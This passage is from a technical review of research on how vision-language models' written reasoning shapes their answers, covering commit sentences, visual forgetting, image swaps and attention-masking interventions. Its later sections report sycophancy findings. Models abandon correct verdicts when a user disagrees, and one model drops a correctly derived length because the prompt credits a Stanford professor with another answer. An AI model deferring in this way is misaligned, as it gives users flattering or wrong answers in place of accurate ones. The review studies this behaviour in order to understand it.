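Zhang used the same method to find where reasoning goes wrong. He took two-option spatial questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it, and made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. He defines the "commit sentence" as the one after which the probability of the correct option drops below 0.5 and stays there.

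Two or three sentences earlier, that probability still averaged 0.73 across seven instruct models. The commit sentence stated a spatial relation in 69% to 89% of cases, 10 to 32 percentage points more often than its position alone would predict. Two larger models checked these sentences against the pictures for one set of overlapping shapes and judged 88.0% of the commit sentences false, compared with 9.4% of similarly placed sentences in reasoning that ended correctly.

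Zhang then classified all 3,014 answers that reasoning had changed from right to wrong on three sets of overlapping shapes. In 56.6% of cases, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In another 23.8%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong answer from it, for example by writing that F is in front of K and then denying that K is behind F. In the remaining 19.6%, the model stated no clear relation.

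To test whether such sentences cause the change, Zhang rewrote the first claim about the two shapes and let the model continue with the picture in view. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 96.4% of these questions correctly without reasoning. A true claim raised its accuracy to 99.2%, and a false one lowered it to 17.6%. In this setting, the text strongly influences the model's answer and doesn't just record one it already had.

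The false sentences don't come from a simple failure to see the picture. Zhang trained a linear classifier on the internal states of three models at the word that stated the relation. Even when the models had written the same claim, the classifier identified which shape was really in front with 88% to 93% accuracy. In 69.5% of the false relations, the model affirmed the relation the question asked about, such as writing that the hexagon is on top when asked whether it is. This bias is also a standing preference, but it affects the answer through the written reasoning.

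Reasoning also weakened the models' tendency to choose the lower shape as the closer one. Without reasoning, four of the seven models did so in 85% to 96% of cases, on a set where that rule is wrong half the time. Writing out their reasoning made all 13 open models in this test rely less on the rule. Over the three sets of overlapping shapes, reasoning corrected 2,502 wrong answers, nearly as many as the right answers it changed to wrong ones.

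Swapping the picture had less effect as the reasoning went on, even when the text was accurate. For questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly both with and without reasoning, replacing the picture with its opposite moved the forced answer by 47.1 points before the model wrote its first true relation, 26.9 points immediately afterwards and 7.8 points two sentences later. The ceiling that limits Zhang's other image effects applies here too, so the decline doesn't establish that the model relied less on the picture.

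### Answers that appear during the reasoning

On some questions, a model has no good early answer to keep. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, showed four models scenes of coloured, partly hidden shapes and asked which side had more red circles. Without reasoning, the models averaged 87% to 91% on separate tests of the skills involved, such as matching colours to objects and comparing quantities, but only 58.6% on the combined question, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning raised the combined score to 75.5%.

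Each picture had a twin in which the other side had more red circles. Without reasoning, the models were right about both pictures in 21.0% of pairs. Given the 58.6% accuracy, they were right about exactly one picture in roughly 75% of pairs, which normally means they chose the same side twice. After reasoning, they were right about both in 61.8% of pairs and about exactly one in roughly 27%. Written reasoning about the current picture therefore made the models more responsive to what the picture showed.

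Xu and colleagues then tested four models at five points: before the reasoning began, a third of the way through, two-thirds of the way through, at the last token of the reasoning, and just before the final choice. At each point they forced an answer and trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the model's internal state. Neither method was consistently accurate before the reasoning began, but both did well in all four models by the last token of the reasoning. In many cases the model could have answered correctly much earlier than it did.

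The paper calls this point answer readiness. Reaching it doesn't show that the model has stopped using the picture, or that it wouldn't update its answer if shown a new one. By then the written reasoning may already contain the counts for each side, and the model can use them when forced to answer. The analysis also leaves out reasoning that never produced an answer, and 16.6% of runs reached the token limit first.

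### Visual forgetting

Later reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three reasoning-trained models at commas, full stops and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the picture, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

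Tian and colleagues attribute this decline to visual forgetting, where a model relies less on the image as its reasoning grows longer. They had GPT-5 classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1, and it labelled 55.23% as perception errors and 33.05% as logic errors. They report that stopping the reasoning earlier could have recovered 32.35% of the perception errors, but elsewhere they describe most of these errors as recoverable. That would fit if 32.35% were a share of all errors instead.

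Both figures exaggerate the benefit of stopping early, because an error counted as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier point. A model guessing independently among four options at ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is loose. The drop from the peak is a better guide, because it also reflects answers that later reasoning corrects.

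They tested their explanation by showing the image again four times during the reasoning, which raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points. Inserting sentences such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an added reward for correctly judging statements about the image partway through its reasoning. Its scores rose by 2% to 4% on average.

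These results are consistent with forgetting, but stopping early also removes any false statements the model would have written later. Zhang found that showing the image again after a short rationale recovered at most 0.8 points, and the gain was small in both studies. His models wrote no more than 512 tokens, so forgetting could still matter in longer reasoning.

Xu and colleagues also tested early stopping, with a detector that checked every 256 tokens whether the model was ready to answer. It cut reasoning by 79.1% on MMStar and 74.5% on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, while average accuracy rose by about 3 points on each. Most of the improvement came from questions on which the model would otherwise have run out of tokens. Across the four models on MMStar, early stopping gained a total of 337 right answers on those questions and lost 149 on questions where the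 full reasoning finished. Later reasoning therefore helped slightly more than it hurt when the model had enough tokens to finish.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend on MMStar, but with older models and a different stopping rule. The detector stopped both Qwen models at the first check on more than 94% of questions, possibly before they reached their best accuracy.

### Record or cause

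The table shows how often reasoning changed the result on the questions from MathVerse and on Zhang's three sets of overlapping shapes.

| Models | Same result before and after (%) | Wrong → right (%) | Right → wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, MathVerse | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, MathVerse | 56 | 42 | 1 |
| Seven instruct models, overlapping shapes | 72 | 13 | 15 |

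The MathVerse questions have four options, so some of the answers in the first column may have changed from one wrong option to another. That can't happen with Zhang's questions, which have only two options, and his models kept their first answer 72% of the time.

A model might keep the same answer because it favored that answer from the start, because it read the picture correctly at once, or because its own written reasoning committed it to that answer. All three would produce a flat curve, since the image never changes and nothing new tests the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues therefore show commitment only in the loose sense that the leading answer stays ahead.

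When a model's answer changes during reasoning, an obvious false premise in the text may not be the cause. In one of Sánchez Villegas and colleagues' examples, two lines cross and the model must find the angle opposite one of 50°. The opposite angle is also 50°, and Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking chose that option when forced to answer before reasoning. Its answer changed to 130° after an opening sentence that only restated the problem. It falsely claimed that the two angles lie side by side on a straight line only later, when 130° was already the leading answer, so the premise seems to have followed the answer. This is only one case, and Zhang's evidence is stronger because it comes from deliberately editing the claim and measuring the effect over many questions.

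Some changes come from claims in the prompt rather than from the model's reasoning about the picture. In another example, the same model worked out a length correctly and confirmed it by a second method. It then chose a different option because the prompt said that a Stanford professor had given that answer.

### Why thinking models fail more after a swap

With a fixed image, thinking models correct more of their first answers than instruct models do, yet VisualSwap found that thinking models lose more accuracy when the image changes. The two tests differ in what the model has to revise. With a fixed image, the first answer is a guess the model is forced to make without reasoning, and for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking it is barely better than chance. After a swap, the model has to reject a complete derivation that it has already written.

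Fan and colleagues' test on real errors supports this explanation, because the image stayed the same but the faulty reasoning was complete. When shown that reasoning, the thinking models corrected fewer mistakes than the instruct models, by 13.9 points for the 8B models and 16.7 points for the 32B models, so the gap can occur without an image swap. But about half of the gap remained without the faulty reasoning (6.8 and 9.4 points). Thinking models make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions, so the ones they do make may be harder to correct.

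Another possible reason is that longer reasoning contains more premises that support the old answer. Shi and colleagues' shortened transcripts don't isolate this effect. If the extra premises were the main problem, deleting the evidence should help thinking models more than instruct models. Fan and colleagues' results for individual models give only limited support for this prediction. The table shows how far deleting the evidence moved the answer margin towards the current answer, compared with deleting other text.

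| Model | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.62 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 1.62 | 2.91 |

Only Kimi-VL shows a large difference. No experiment here has varied the number of premises while keeping the length and conclusion the same.

Thinking models might instead rely more on whatever they have written. Zhang's results don't show this for Qwen3-VL-8B. On one set, the instruct version followed false written relations in 99% of cases and the thinking version in 98%. But with the instruct version already at 99%, the test had little room to show greater reliance in the thinking version.

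Both results could occur if a model's written reasoning is more accurate but the model relies on it just as much. Two other thinking models in Zhang's study, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points from reasoning because the relations they wrote were more accurate than their direct answers. When those relations were false, the models still followed them in 94% to 99% of cases. A model like this would correct many poor first answers while the image stayed the same, then make more mistakes once the image changed and its text was out of date.

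Thinking models did no better when Shi and colleagues swapped the image during the reasoning, so a lack of room to reconsider doesn't explain the gap. Training on problems in which the image never changes could also contribute, but none of these studies tests that directly or exchanges reasoning between the two kinds of model. If an instruct model continuing a thinking model's text failed as often as the thinking model, the text would be mainly responsible for the gap. If it still updated more often, the cause would more likely lie in the thinking model itself.

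## Measuring and changing what the answer attends to

A model that still answers 120° with the 50° diagram in view may have stopped using the diagram, or it may be using the diagram but giving more weight to the "60°" in its own text. Both produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have measured how much open-weight models attend to the image while answering, and have then changed that amount.

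### Attention before and after a second look

Each layer of a language model runs many attention computations in parallel, called heads. Shi and colleagues added up the attention that a new token gives to all the image tokens and averaged the total over the heads:

S(t) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(t, v)

Here Aₕ(t, v) is the weight that head h gives to image token v when the model writes token t, and H is the number of heads. The reported scores are often above 1, the maximum for a share of attention, so they are presumably percentages.

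In 100 sampled cases, the researchers compared the 100 tokens before a second look with the 100 tokens after it. In one condition, the model's own turn contained the sentence about checking the figure, and in the other, a user asked the model to look again. The table shows the average of the four layers the researchers report for each model, along with accuracy on the full benchmark.

| Qwen3-VL model | Attention, own check | Attention, user's request | Accuracy, own check (%) | Accuracy, user's request (%) |
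|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 2.08 → 4.05 | 2.11 → 5.87 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| 8B Thinking | 2.33 → 4.22 | 1.62 → 5.21 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 1.03 → 1.86 | 0.99 → 2.73 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B Thinking | 0.95 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 1.96 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

Shi and colleagues found that attention to the image rose by 72% to 94% after the sentence about checking, so the models did look more, though they still mostly gave the wrong answer. Their conclusion that the models say they will look without really looking is starker than these figures.

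The user's request raised the score more than the model's own check did, but for the thinking models part of the difference comes from a lower starting score. The two starting scores should be about the same, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. They nearly match for the instruct models, but for the thinking models the score before the user's request is 30% to 49% lower than the score before the model's own check. The two conditions must therefore have differed in the text or in the tokens measured. Chat templates that delete earlier thinking could be one reason.

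The scores after the second look are a safer comparison, and they don't track accuracy well. The 235B thinking model gave the image 19% more attention after the user's request than after its own check, and its accuracy was 51 points higher. The 235B instruct model gave the image 47% more attention, but its accuracy was only 17 points higher. In layer 57, the last of the four, the thinking model's scores were almost identical in both cases (1.20 and 1.21).

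These averages could hide an important change. If a single head began attending to the "50°" label, the average over all heads would barely move, and the score doesn't show which part of the picture the model attends to. But the total amount of attention isn't enough to explain why the user's request works so much better.

### Doubling the attention to the image

To test whether more attention to the image would help, Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on all image tokens, in every layer and head, while the model continued from its old reasoning. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct version. Both remained well below their accuracy without any earlier text (76.0% and 69.1%, respectively).

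The researchers describe this as direct causal evidence that the failure comes from too little visual attention. The result shows that strengthening the image's influence helps, but not that this influence was unusually weak to begin with. Strengthening it would also help a model whose notes outweighed a normal reading of the diagram. In the log-odds model from the opening section, doubling the attention increases the image's contribution, w·v, regardless of what caused the wrong answer.

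We can't use the size of the recovery to distinguish stale evidence from commitment. Stale evidence predicts a larger gain than commitment does when the image provides stronger evidence, but nobody has shown that doubling an attention weight doubles the image's effect on the log-odds. The researchers also didn't test whether doubling the attention to something else would produce a similar recovery.

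The user's request took the 8B thinking model to 67.5%, further than doubling attention did, although it raised attention in the four measured layers by only 23% compared with the model's own check. The request must therefore do something besides increase total attention. It may direct attention to the relevant part of the picture or make the model rely less on its old text.

### Why attention falls during long reasoning

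*Look Light, Think Heavy* examines attention over a whole chain of reasoning. Its main example is Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on mathematical and logical problems. As the model's reasoning grew longer, it attended more to its own reasoning tokens and less to the image.

Some of this decline happens because the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 500 text tokens, the image would get two-thirds of it, but with 4,000 text tokens it would get only one-fifth. The paper shows how attention shifts but doesn't test whether changing the attention changes the answer.

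The same study divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model questioned its reading of the picture and where it questioned its argument. Doubts about the picture became steadily rarer, while doubts about the argument peaked around the middle. Both kinds of doubt became more common when the researchers covered important details with a mosaic, so the models did react to what was in the image, but they still seldom declined to answer.

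Fewer remarks about the picture might mean that the model is neglecting it, or that the model has finished processing it and moved on to the calculation. Removing access to the picture can distinguish these possibilities, because this should hurt performance only if the model still needs the picture.

### Cutting off the image during the answer

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* reports such an experiment, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. At a chosen point, the researchers stopped new tokens from attending to the image tokens. They did this by adding minus infinity to the relevant attention scores before the softmax, which makes those weights zero. The model kept everything it had already computed, including any visual information it had carried into the question or its earlier words. The measure is the loss of accuracy:

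knockout loss = accuracy with access − accuracy after the cut

The main task uses a picture divided into four quadrants containing colored shapes. The conversation first establishes which quadrant contains, for example, the only red triangle. The model then has to count the blue objects in that quadrant, which requires colors that the conversation hasn't mentioned.

Cutting access to the image just before the model wrote the first of these colors lowered accuracy by 16.7 points. Cutting it after the model had written enough to determine the count did not change accuracy (0.0 points). In a harder version, the model also couldn't attend to the image while it processed the second question, and accuracy fell by 29.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

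The researchers then let the model keep attending to the stored image states, but replaced them with those from a recolored picture that had a different correct count. This moved the model's answers toward the new count only if the replacement came before the model had written the colors. The model behaved much as models do in VisualSwap.

The content of the text mattered more than its length. In one comparison, the first reply in the conversation used 95 tokens to list the objects in the quadrant, either with or without their colors. Cutting off the image caused almost no loss of accuracy when the reply included the colors, but accuracy fell when it gave only the shapes. On questions about real photographs, a description with the needed colors also protected the model's accuracy, while unrelated text of the same length did not.

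These results suggest that a model may attend little to the image because it has already written down what it needs. Once it has correctly written "the marked angle is 60°", for example, only arithmetic remains, and attending to the diagram again would add nothing. Low attention at that stage is harmful only if what the model wrote is wrong or the image changes.

The written text is only part of the explanation, however. The researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer, generated under normal conditions, and varied whether it could attend to the image while processing the second question. Cutting off access to the image after those tokens lowered the score by 6 points if the model had access to the image during the question and by 14 points if it didn't. The model had evidently stored some visual information that wasn't in the written text.

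The paper acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out commitment either. By the time a model has written all the relevant colors, it has also generated more text and may have settled on an answer. Any of these changes could make the picture matter less. The results before and after the colors come from one model and synthetic pictures, and the rule for choosing the cutoff used the objects' true colors.

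### When the image still favors the right answer

Even when a model gets a question wrong without anyone swapping the picture, the image may still favor the right answer at the end of the reasoning. Pan and colleagues looked for this in multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly.

They first measured the model's preference among the options after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. They call an error a premature commitment if the wrong option took the lead by the halfway point and kept it at every later check. This happened in 33.8% of errors. In the other two-thirds or so, the model settled on its final answer later. The early lead was also small. On average, the right option led 0.285 to 0.268 before the reasoning began, and the wrong one led 0.285 to 0.266 a quarter of the way through.

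The researchers then replaced the picture with a blank image, a blurred copy or an unrelated image, leaving the question and reasoning unchanged. They define the visual lift of an option o as

V(o) = P(o; I) − ⅓ [P(o; blank) + P(o; blurred) + P(o; unrelated)]

where P(o; I) is the option's probability with the original image. If 130° has a probability of 0.40 with the real diagram and averages 0.30 with the replacements, its visual lift is 0.10.

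Between the start and the end of the reasoning, the average visual lift of the right option rose from 0.036 to 0.074, and that of the wrong option fell from 0.026 to 0.015. On this measure, the image's support for the right answer roughly doubled while the model reasoned toward the wrong one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply uses the image less as the text grows. But visual lift is a difference in probabilities, so, like Zhang's image effect, it doesn't measure the weight w directly.

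A third measure multiplied each attention weight on the image by how sensitive an option's score was to small changes in that weight. In the middle and later layers, this measure averaged 0.954 for the right option and 0.099 for the wrong one. The right option's score therefore still seemed to depend on the image at the last step.

These averages don't describe every error. In a related test on the model's internal states, the image supported the right option more than the chosen one in 61.3% of errors. In the other 39%, relying more on the image might not help. Pan and colleagues warn that these measurements are correlational and don't give a full causal account of the decision.

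### Moving attention from text to image

Pan and colleagues used these findings to design a fix called Text-to-Visual Evidence Reallocation. It leaves the reasoning unchanged and reruns only the line that states the answer.

The model first answers normally. The software then marks the text connected with the chosen option: its label and wording in the question, every explicit mention of it in the reasoning, and the last sentence or line before the answer. It also selects the quarter of the image tokens most closely related to the question and options. This selection penalizes tokens that the text as a whole attends to heavily, since those are often general landmarks in the picture.

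When the model writes the answer again, the software moves some attention from the marked text to the selected parts of the image. If the marked text receives a total attention of M, the amount moved is

m = min(0.6M, 0.20)

For example, if the text receives 30% of the attention, the software moves 18 percentage points to the image. If it receives 50%, the cap limits the transfer to 20 points. The change applies only to new answer tokens and only in the last two-thirds of the layers.

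The method raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.17 to 2.98). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and changed 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers to wrong ones. This is causal evidence that attention at the final step affects the answer. But more than 80% of the errors remained, so in most cases either the problem arose earlier or this transfer was too weak to fix it.

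The ablation, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, shows which parts mattered:

| Change at the answer line | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer again without changing attention | 0.4 |
| Take attention from the marked text, without moving it to the image | 1.4 |
| Move it to a random quarter of the image | 0.4 |
| Move it to the whole image | 1.6 |
| Move it to the selected quarter | 3.2 |

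Moving attention to random parts of the image helped no more than answering again. Where the attention went therefore mattered at least as much as the amount, which may also be why Shi and colleagues' attention totals predict accuracy so poorly. The gains in this table are probably somewhat overstated, because the baseline and best scores match those on the questions the researchers used for tuning.

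### Mentions of the answer and the last sentence

The ablation also tested the two kinds of marked text separately. Taking attention only from the mentions of the chosen answer raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 points for taking it only from the last sentence of reasoning. The gain from the answer mentions seems to conflict with the very small effect that Fan and colleagues found when they deleted the answer span.

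However, Fan and colleagues' deletion left earlier mentions of the answer in place, while Pan and colleagues reduced attention to all explicit mentions of the answer and to the option's wording in the question.

Pan and colleagues also didn't compare the answer with the evidence for it. Their alternative was a single sentence, which in the angle problem might be "so the other angle is 120°". The sentence about the 60° label would usually come earlier, and the method would leave attention to it unchanged. The ablation therefore doesn't show that mentions of an answer matter more than its premises, but it does suggest that repeated mentions have some influence of their own.

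The interventions also differ in timing. Pan and colleagues intervene when the model has finished reasoning and only has to name an option, so it can easily finish by copying a label. After an image swap, the model can keep reasoning and may use an old premise in a new calculation.

### Hiding the old reasoning

Fan and colleagues tried a stronger intervention, the Fresh-State Attention Firewall, which prevents the model from attending to its old reasoning at all. The old text stays in the transcript, and the software adds a user turn after it with a request to answer the same question from the current image only. The model then writes a new response.

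Let F contain the tokens of the new question and the new response, and let R⁻ contain the old reasoning. For a token q that is attending to an earlier token k, the software adds this mask to the attention score:

M(q, k) = −∞ if q is in F and k is in R⁻, and 0 otherwise

In every layer, the mask makes each new token's attention weight on the old reasoning zero after the softmax. The token can still attend to the image, the original question and the other new tokens, and the weights on these rise so that they sum to one.

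The mask must cover the new question as well as the new response because the model processes the question before it starts to answer. If the mask covered only the response, the question's tokens could attend to "the marked angle is 60°" and store some of that information in their internal states. The response could then pick it up from the question's tokens without attending to the old reasoning.

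A test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows that this indirect route matters. Masking only the response made the model repeat its old answer less often, lowering the prior-answer rate by 35.2 points. But it didn't help the model find the new answer, and the visual update rate fell by 2.6 points. Masking the question as well lowered the prior-answer rate by 31.5 points and raised the update rate by 18.7.

The main test used 1,800 eligible model and image-pair combinations from five Qwen models. Across all of them, the update rate rose from 35.28% to 53.61%, and the prior-answer rate fell from 39.22% to 3.67%. The average answer margin rose from −5.49 to +2.97.

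The full mask shows that nearly all the prior answers depended on access to the old reasoning. Because it works like deleting the whole transcript, it can't show which part of the text was responsible or distinguish the effect of stale premises from that of commitment.

### Answers that match neither image

The share of responses matching neither picture, found by subtracting the two rates from 100%, rose from about 25.5% to 42.7%. (The paper's own figures are slightly higher, 26.06% and 43.17%, because a few responses matched both answers.) The prior-answer rate fell by 35.6 points, but the current-answer rate rose by only about half that much.

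The rise is very uneven across the five models. The last column below comes from the same subtraction.

| Model | Current answer (%) | Prior answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B Instruct | 23.6 → 42.3 | 41.2 → 9.7 | 35.2 → 47.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 49.5 → 65.5 | 27.6 → 6.0 | 22.9 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 15.8 → 35.8 | 56.2 → 1.0 | 28.0 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 59.0 → 74.2 | 19.6 → 1.6 | 21.4 → 24.2 |
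| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 31.8 → 53.8 | 47.2 → 1.6 | 21.0 → 44.6 |

The two thinking models account for almost four-fifths of the additional answers that match neither picture. A likely reason is again the 256-token limit on each response. The limit was the same with and without the mask, but a model that continues its old text can repeat a finished answer in a few words, while a thinking model has to start again when the mask is applied.

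If so, the update rates with the mask understate how well the thinking models can read the current picture. Unfinished responses would also lower the prior-answer rate, since a response without an answer can't match the old one, but they can't explain most of that drop. Among the 8B thinking model's responses that matched at least one of the two answers, roughly 78% contained the prior answer without the mask and 3% with it. The answer margin, which doesn't require a finished response, moved in the same direction.

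The token limit is a less convincing explanation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which isn't a thinking model and still matched neither answer 48% of the time. The mask also did some harm. Of the 625 responses that gave only the current answer without the mask, 17.6% no longer did so with it, and hardly any of these switched to the prior answer. Some of the models may have needed correct parts of the old reasoning, such as the rule that angles on a straight line add up to 180°. A response may also become confused if it refers to text the model can no longer use.

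The mask is much better at removing an outdated answer than at producing a correct one. These new wrong answers would leave a user no better informed, although a change in the answer when the model processes the visual input again could signal that something needs checking. Running the same test with a higher token limit would show how many of the responses were just unfinished.

### Describing the picture before reading the text

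A less drastic approach is to have the model describe the picture before showing it the misleading text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on 499 pictures that conflict with common sense. They paired each picture with a false sentence supporting the answer one would expect in an ordinary scene. The model did not write these sentences, so the experiment concerns misleading text in general and doesn't directly test whether a model sticks to its own conclusions.

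The full method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model sees only the picture and the question and writes a description. In the second, it receives the question, the description and the false sentence, but not the picture, and gives the answer. In this second call, the model is instructed to favor the description when that description is confident and contradicts the sentence. The control uses the same two calls but includes the false sentence in the first one as well. The table gives accuracy for each setup.

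| Model | Picture and text together (%) | Description alone (%) | Two calls, text visible in both (%) | Two calls, text hidden from the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

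The last two columns show the effect of leaving the false sentence out of the first call, which writes the description. Leaving it out raised accuracy by 20.5 points in GPT-5.1 and by 3.5 to 8.2 points in four other models, but Kimi-K2.5 did 5.2 points better when the first call included it. Qwen3-Instruct did best with the picture and text together.

Splitting the task into two calls helped five of the six models even when the false sentence was visible throughout, and it helped each of those five more than hiding the sentence did. For most of these models, then, distorting the description was not the main way the sentence did harm. The results fit a model that can describe the picture adequately but gives the text too much weight when it chooses an answer. GPT-5.1 is a partial exception, since the sentence seems to have affected its description considerably. The two-call method also gives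 explicit instructions for resolving conflicts, which may account for some of the improvement.

The second call improved on the description alone by 20 to 44 points, although it received no new visual information. Part of that gain may come from turning a long description into a direct answer. The false sentence could also help by showing which detail of the picture is in dispute. That might explain why Kimi-K2.5 wrote more useful descriptions when it could see the sentence.

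The wording of the text also matters. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for a subset of 100 pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with picture and text together, compared with 7.9% in the main test. Kimi-K2.5 scored 88.0% there with everything together and 72.0% with the full two-call method. Hiding text from a model is therefore not a generally safe default, even when the text is false.

### Which explanations become less likely

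These interventions are evidence against the idea that length alone makes a model stop using the image. In the quadrant task, two replies of equal length had very different effects depending on whether they contained the needed colors. Low attention to the image may still contribute, since doubling that attention helped, but the total amount of attention explains little of the difference between a model's own check and a user's request.

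A general failure to see the picture is also a less likely explanation, because many models recovered the right answer when researchers changed only how the models used their text and image. Pan and colleagues' measurements indicate that such a failure could still explain a substantial minority of ordinary errors. Models also almost never gave the prior answer when the mask was applied, which confirms that a standing preference for that answer explains little of the image-swap results.

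These experiments don't rule out stale-evidence reuse, reasonable trust in earlier notes or commitment. All three predict that a model will use the picture less once it has written down what it needs, and that hiding the text will undo the effect. To separate commitment from the other two, researchers would have to vary the strength of a new, conflicting image while keeping the old reasoning in view, which none of these experiments did.

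## Comparing rationales with bare answers, and early images with late ones

Researchers can vary whether an answer comes with reasons, who gave it, or whether the image comes before or after the text, while keeping everything else the same. Unlike changing a model's attention, this doesn't require access to its weights, so it also works on closed models. Most of these experiments use text alone, and it isn't obvious how far their results apply to images.

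### A verdict with and without its reasons

One could directly test whether a model anchors on the answer span by showing it only "the answer is 120°" in one run and the full derivation in another. Huang and Zhang (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, using moral questions and closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user says.

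Each model judged whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable in 240 short stories. Huang and Zhang first asked each model about each story 21 times to learn which verdict it usually gave. They then put a verdict into the model's previous turn, either alone, with a rationale that the same model had written, or with a rationale twice as long, and asked for a final answer.

The table covers stories where the planted verdict was the one the model gave less often and no user objected. The first row shows how often the model would return to its usual verdict if it ignored the planted one.

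| Text in the previous turn | Returned to usual verdict (%) |
|---|---|
| None (expected rate) | 79 |
| Verdict alone | 42 |
| Verdict and rationale | 31 |
| Verdict and longer rationale | 29 |

The bare verdict lowered the rate by 37 points, and adding the rationale lowered it by another 11. An answer in the context can therefore override a model's existing preference even without supporting reasoning. Fan and colleagues deleted the answer span, but their test couldn't show this because the answer still appeared elsewhere in the reasoning.

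Huang and Zhang also tested whether a rationale protects an answer when a user disagrees. They planted the verdict that the model usually gave and had the user claim to be fairly confident of the opposite. Models switched more often when the user disagreed, and a rationale reduced this increase by only 3.1 points compared with the verdict alone. In four of the nine models, the user's opinion had almost no effect even on a bare verdict, so a rationale had little to prevent. In the other five, the rationale reduced the increase by 6.3 points. The reduction exceeded 5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but the rationale made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less stable.

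Much of this protection came from the length and form of the text. In the four Anthropic models, text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument was on average only 2.2 points less protective than a real rationale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because its real rationale was 14.2 points more protective than neutral filler.

These figures probably understate the effect a rationale can have after an image swap. A derivation about an earlier image can rest on outdated premises, but a moral rationale can't, because the story it interprets hasn't changed. The user in these experiments also gave an opinion, whereas a new diagram provides evidence.

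### Adding a derivation to a wrong answer

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems are closer to the angle problem. A program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model must determine whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the complete working or only the final value and verdict, and then had a user disagree.

When the planted answer was right, an objection made the model abandon it 17 to 32 points more often if the model saw only the value and verdict, but only 4 to 6 points more often if it also saw the working. The researchers then introduced an error into one round so that the working led to a wrong answer. Showing this flawed working also reduced the effect of two objections, by 29.2 and 41.1 points, compared with showing the wrong answer alone.

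This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that text containing evidence accounts for most of the effect. However, Sonnet's replies also depended on whether the derivation was correct. It corrected faulty working in 57% of replies to one objection and 38% of replies to the other, but abandoned correct working in only 6% and 4%.

The result comes from one model and about 20 problem settings. In new versions of the program, correct working no longer clearly protected the answer, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the effect reversed under one kind of objection. Sonnet could also find the error by recalculating from the text, which isn't possible after an image swap.

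### When old reasoning conflicts with a new passage

Li, Shi and Li (2026) ran a text version of the image swap in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They took questions that require facts from two passages and edited the passages to support a different answer, for example by changing where Jimmy Fallon was born. Each model reasoned about one version and then answered with the other version in view.

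The researchers compared two layouts, using questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In the continuation layout, the current passages came first, followed by the old reasoning in the model's own thinking and then a short answer. In the other layout, they sent a separate request with the old reasoning in the user's message and the passages last. The model could not reason further in either layout.

| Model and question set | Followed current passages, continuation (%) | Followed current passages, separate request (%) |
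|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1 | 60.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7 | 40.7 |

With the same model, reasoning and passages, the layout determined whether the model usually followed the old reasoning or the passages when they disagreed. Yet the old reasoning was about equally useful in both layouts. When it agreed with the passages, it raised accuracy by 5 to 14 points in the continuation layout and by 4 to 19 points in the separate request. A model can therefore benefit from its old reasoning without always following it. Deleting the reasoning would show that it matters, but not which source the model follows when the two disagree.

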